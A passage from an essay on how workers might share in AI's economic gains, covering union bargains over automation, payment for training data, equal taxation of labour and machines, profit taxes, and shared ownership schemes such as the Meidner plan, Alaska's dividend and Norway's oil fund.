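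Older bargains over machines show who tends to gain. In 1960 dockworkers on the American West Coast let shipping companies introduce labour-saving methods, and later containers, in return for generous retirement benefits. The deal served established members well, but Resnikoff points out that a generation of junior dockworkers, the "B-men", did not qualify and still did the hardest work. The meatpackers' union accepted power tools in return for somewhat better pensions and the right to transfer to other jobs. It also sent laid-off members on training courses, which its president later said had prepared them to be "unemployed at a higher level of skill". The union disintegrated, and much of the industry is no longer unionised.

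A deal that compensates current workers may thus leave out the people who would have joined them. This matters for AI because the clearest losses so far seem to fall on young people who don't get hired, and who therefore have no union to represent them at the companies where they would have worked.

### Paying people for their data

Paying people for training data answers the complaint that AI captures their labour, which Acemoglu and colleagues call expertise theft. The Writers Guild's new contract is only a small step towards this. A studio must tell the Guild if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the Guild can then ask to discuss payment, but the contract doesn't guarantee writers any.

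Some authors have received money. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year AI training licence, half of what the AI company would pay. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 a book to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, although the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal. These sums are welcome, but they are far too small to replace an income and don't stop writers' rates from falling. Payment would do more for workers whose employer trains a model on their performance, such as the best customer-support agents, if they bargained for it together.

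### Taxing machines and taxing their owners

People often confuse two purposes of taxes. A government can tax labour and machinery equally, so that firms don't automate just to pay less tax, or it can tax AI's profits and give the money away.

The case for equal taxation comes from a 2020 study by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo. They estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25 to 33 per cent but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent. Suppose a job costs a firm $100 in wages and a machine could do it for $110, before taxes of 25 per cent on the wages and 5 per cent on the machine. After tax, the person costs $125 and the machine $115.50, so the firm automates the job even though the machine uses more resources. In their model, setting the best possible tax rates would raise employment by 4 per cent and the labour share by 0.8 percentage points.

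That would undo less than a tenth of the fall in the American labour share since 2000. The result also depends on the assumption that cheaper machines displace people. Mark Curtis, Daniel Garrett and colleagues found that a tax break for investment in American factories increased employment as well as investment, though not wages. Those factories bought machines that needed operators, and AI agents may not, so the finding may be a poor guide to AI. Still, equal taxes look like a sensible correction that would do little about machines that really are cheaper than people.

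Altman and Amodei have proposed taxing profits and redistributing them, which answers the argument's last step, that the project is wrong. The tax would not restore the price of skills, but the people whose skills lost value would no longer bear the loss. So far these taxes are only proposals, and Brynjolfsson's worry applies to them because a legislature that can pass such a tax can also repeal it.

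### Owning the machines

Shared ownership is meant to address the source of the problem. If translators owned the translation software, they would get back as profit what they lost in fees. But it is hard for workers to get the shares. In 1976 the Swedish economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies put a fifth of their profits each year into new shares for funds that workers controlled. A company that earned 10 per cent a year on its value would have issued the funds new shares worth 2 per cent of its value each year, and they would have owned half of it after about 35 years. Sweden had some of the strongest unions in the world at the time, but employers fought the plan, and only a much weaker version became law in 1983. The next conservative government abolished it in the early 1990s.

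Alaska's public dividend has lasted longer. The state invests part of its oil income in a fund and has paid every eligible resident an annual dividend since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part time. The oil industry could do without nearly all Alaskans, yet they have kept receiving a share of the oil income, which counts against Brynjolfsson's fear that redistribution must fail. But since 2016 politicians have paid less than the formula in state law provides. In 2025 residents got $1,000, when the formula would have given them well over $3,000. Residents could not stop the cut, though they still benefited from some of the money because the legislature spent much of the difference on public services.

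Alaska's dividend is also far too small to live on, and the state collects its oil money on its own territory. Most countries have no leading AI company to tax or own, so the people whose work becomes cheaper may live in one country and the shareholders in another. The Czech government could buy shares in American companies, but at a market price that already reflects the profits investors expect.

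Oil-rich countries are the closest precedent for wealth that needs few workers. In many of them a small elite keeps most of the money, whereas Norway has put its oil revenue into a public fund worth several hundred thousand dollars per citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with strong unions when companies found its oil in 1969. If that explains the difference, workers have the best chance of securing a share of the wealth from AI while employers still need them.
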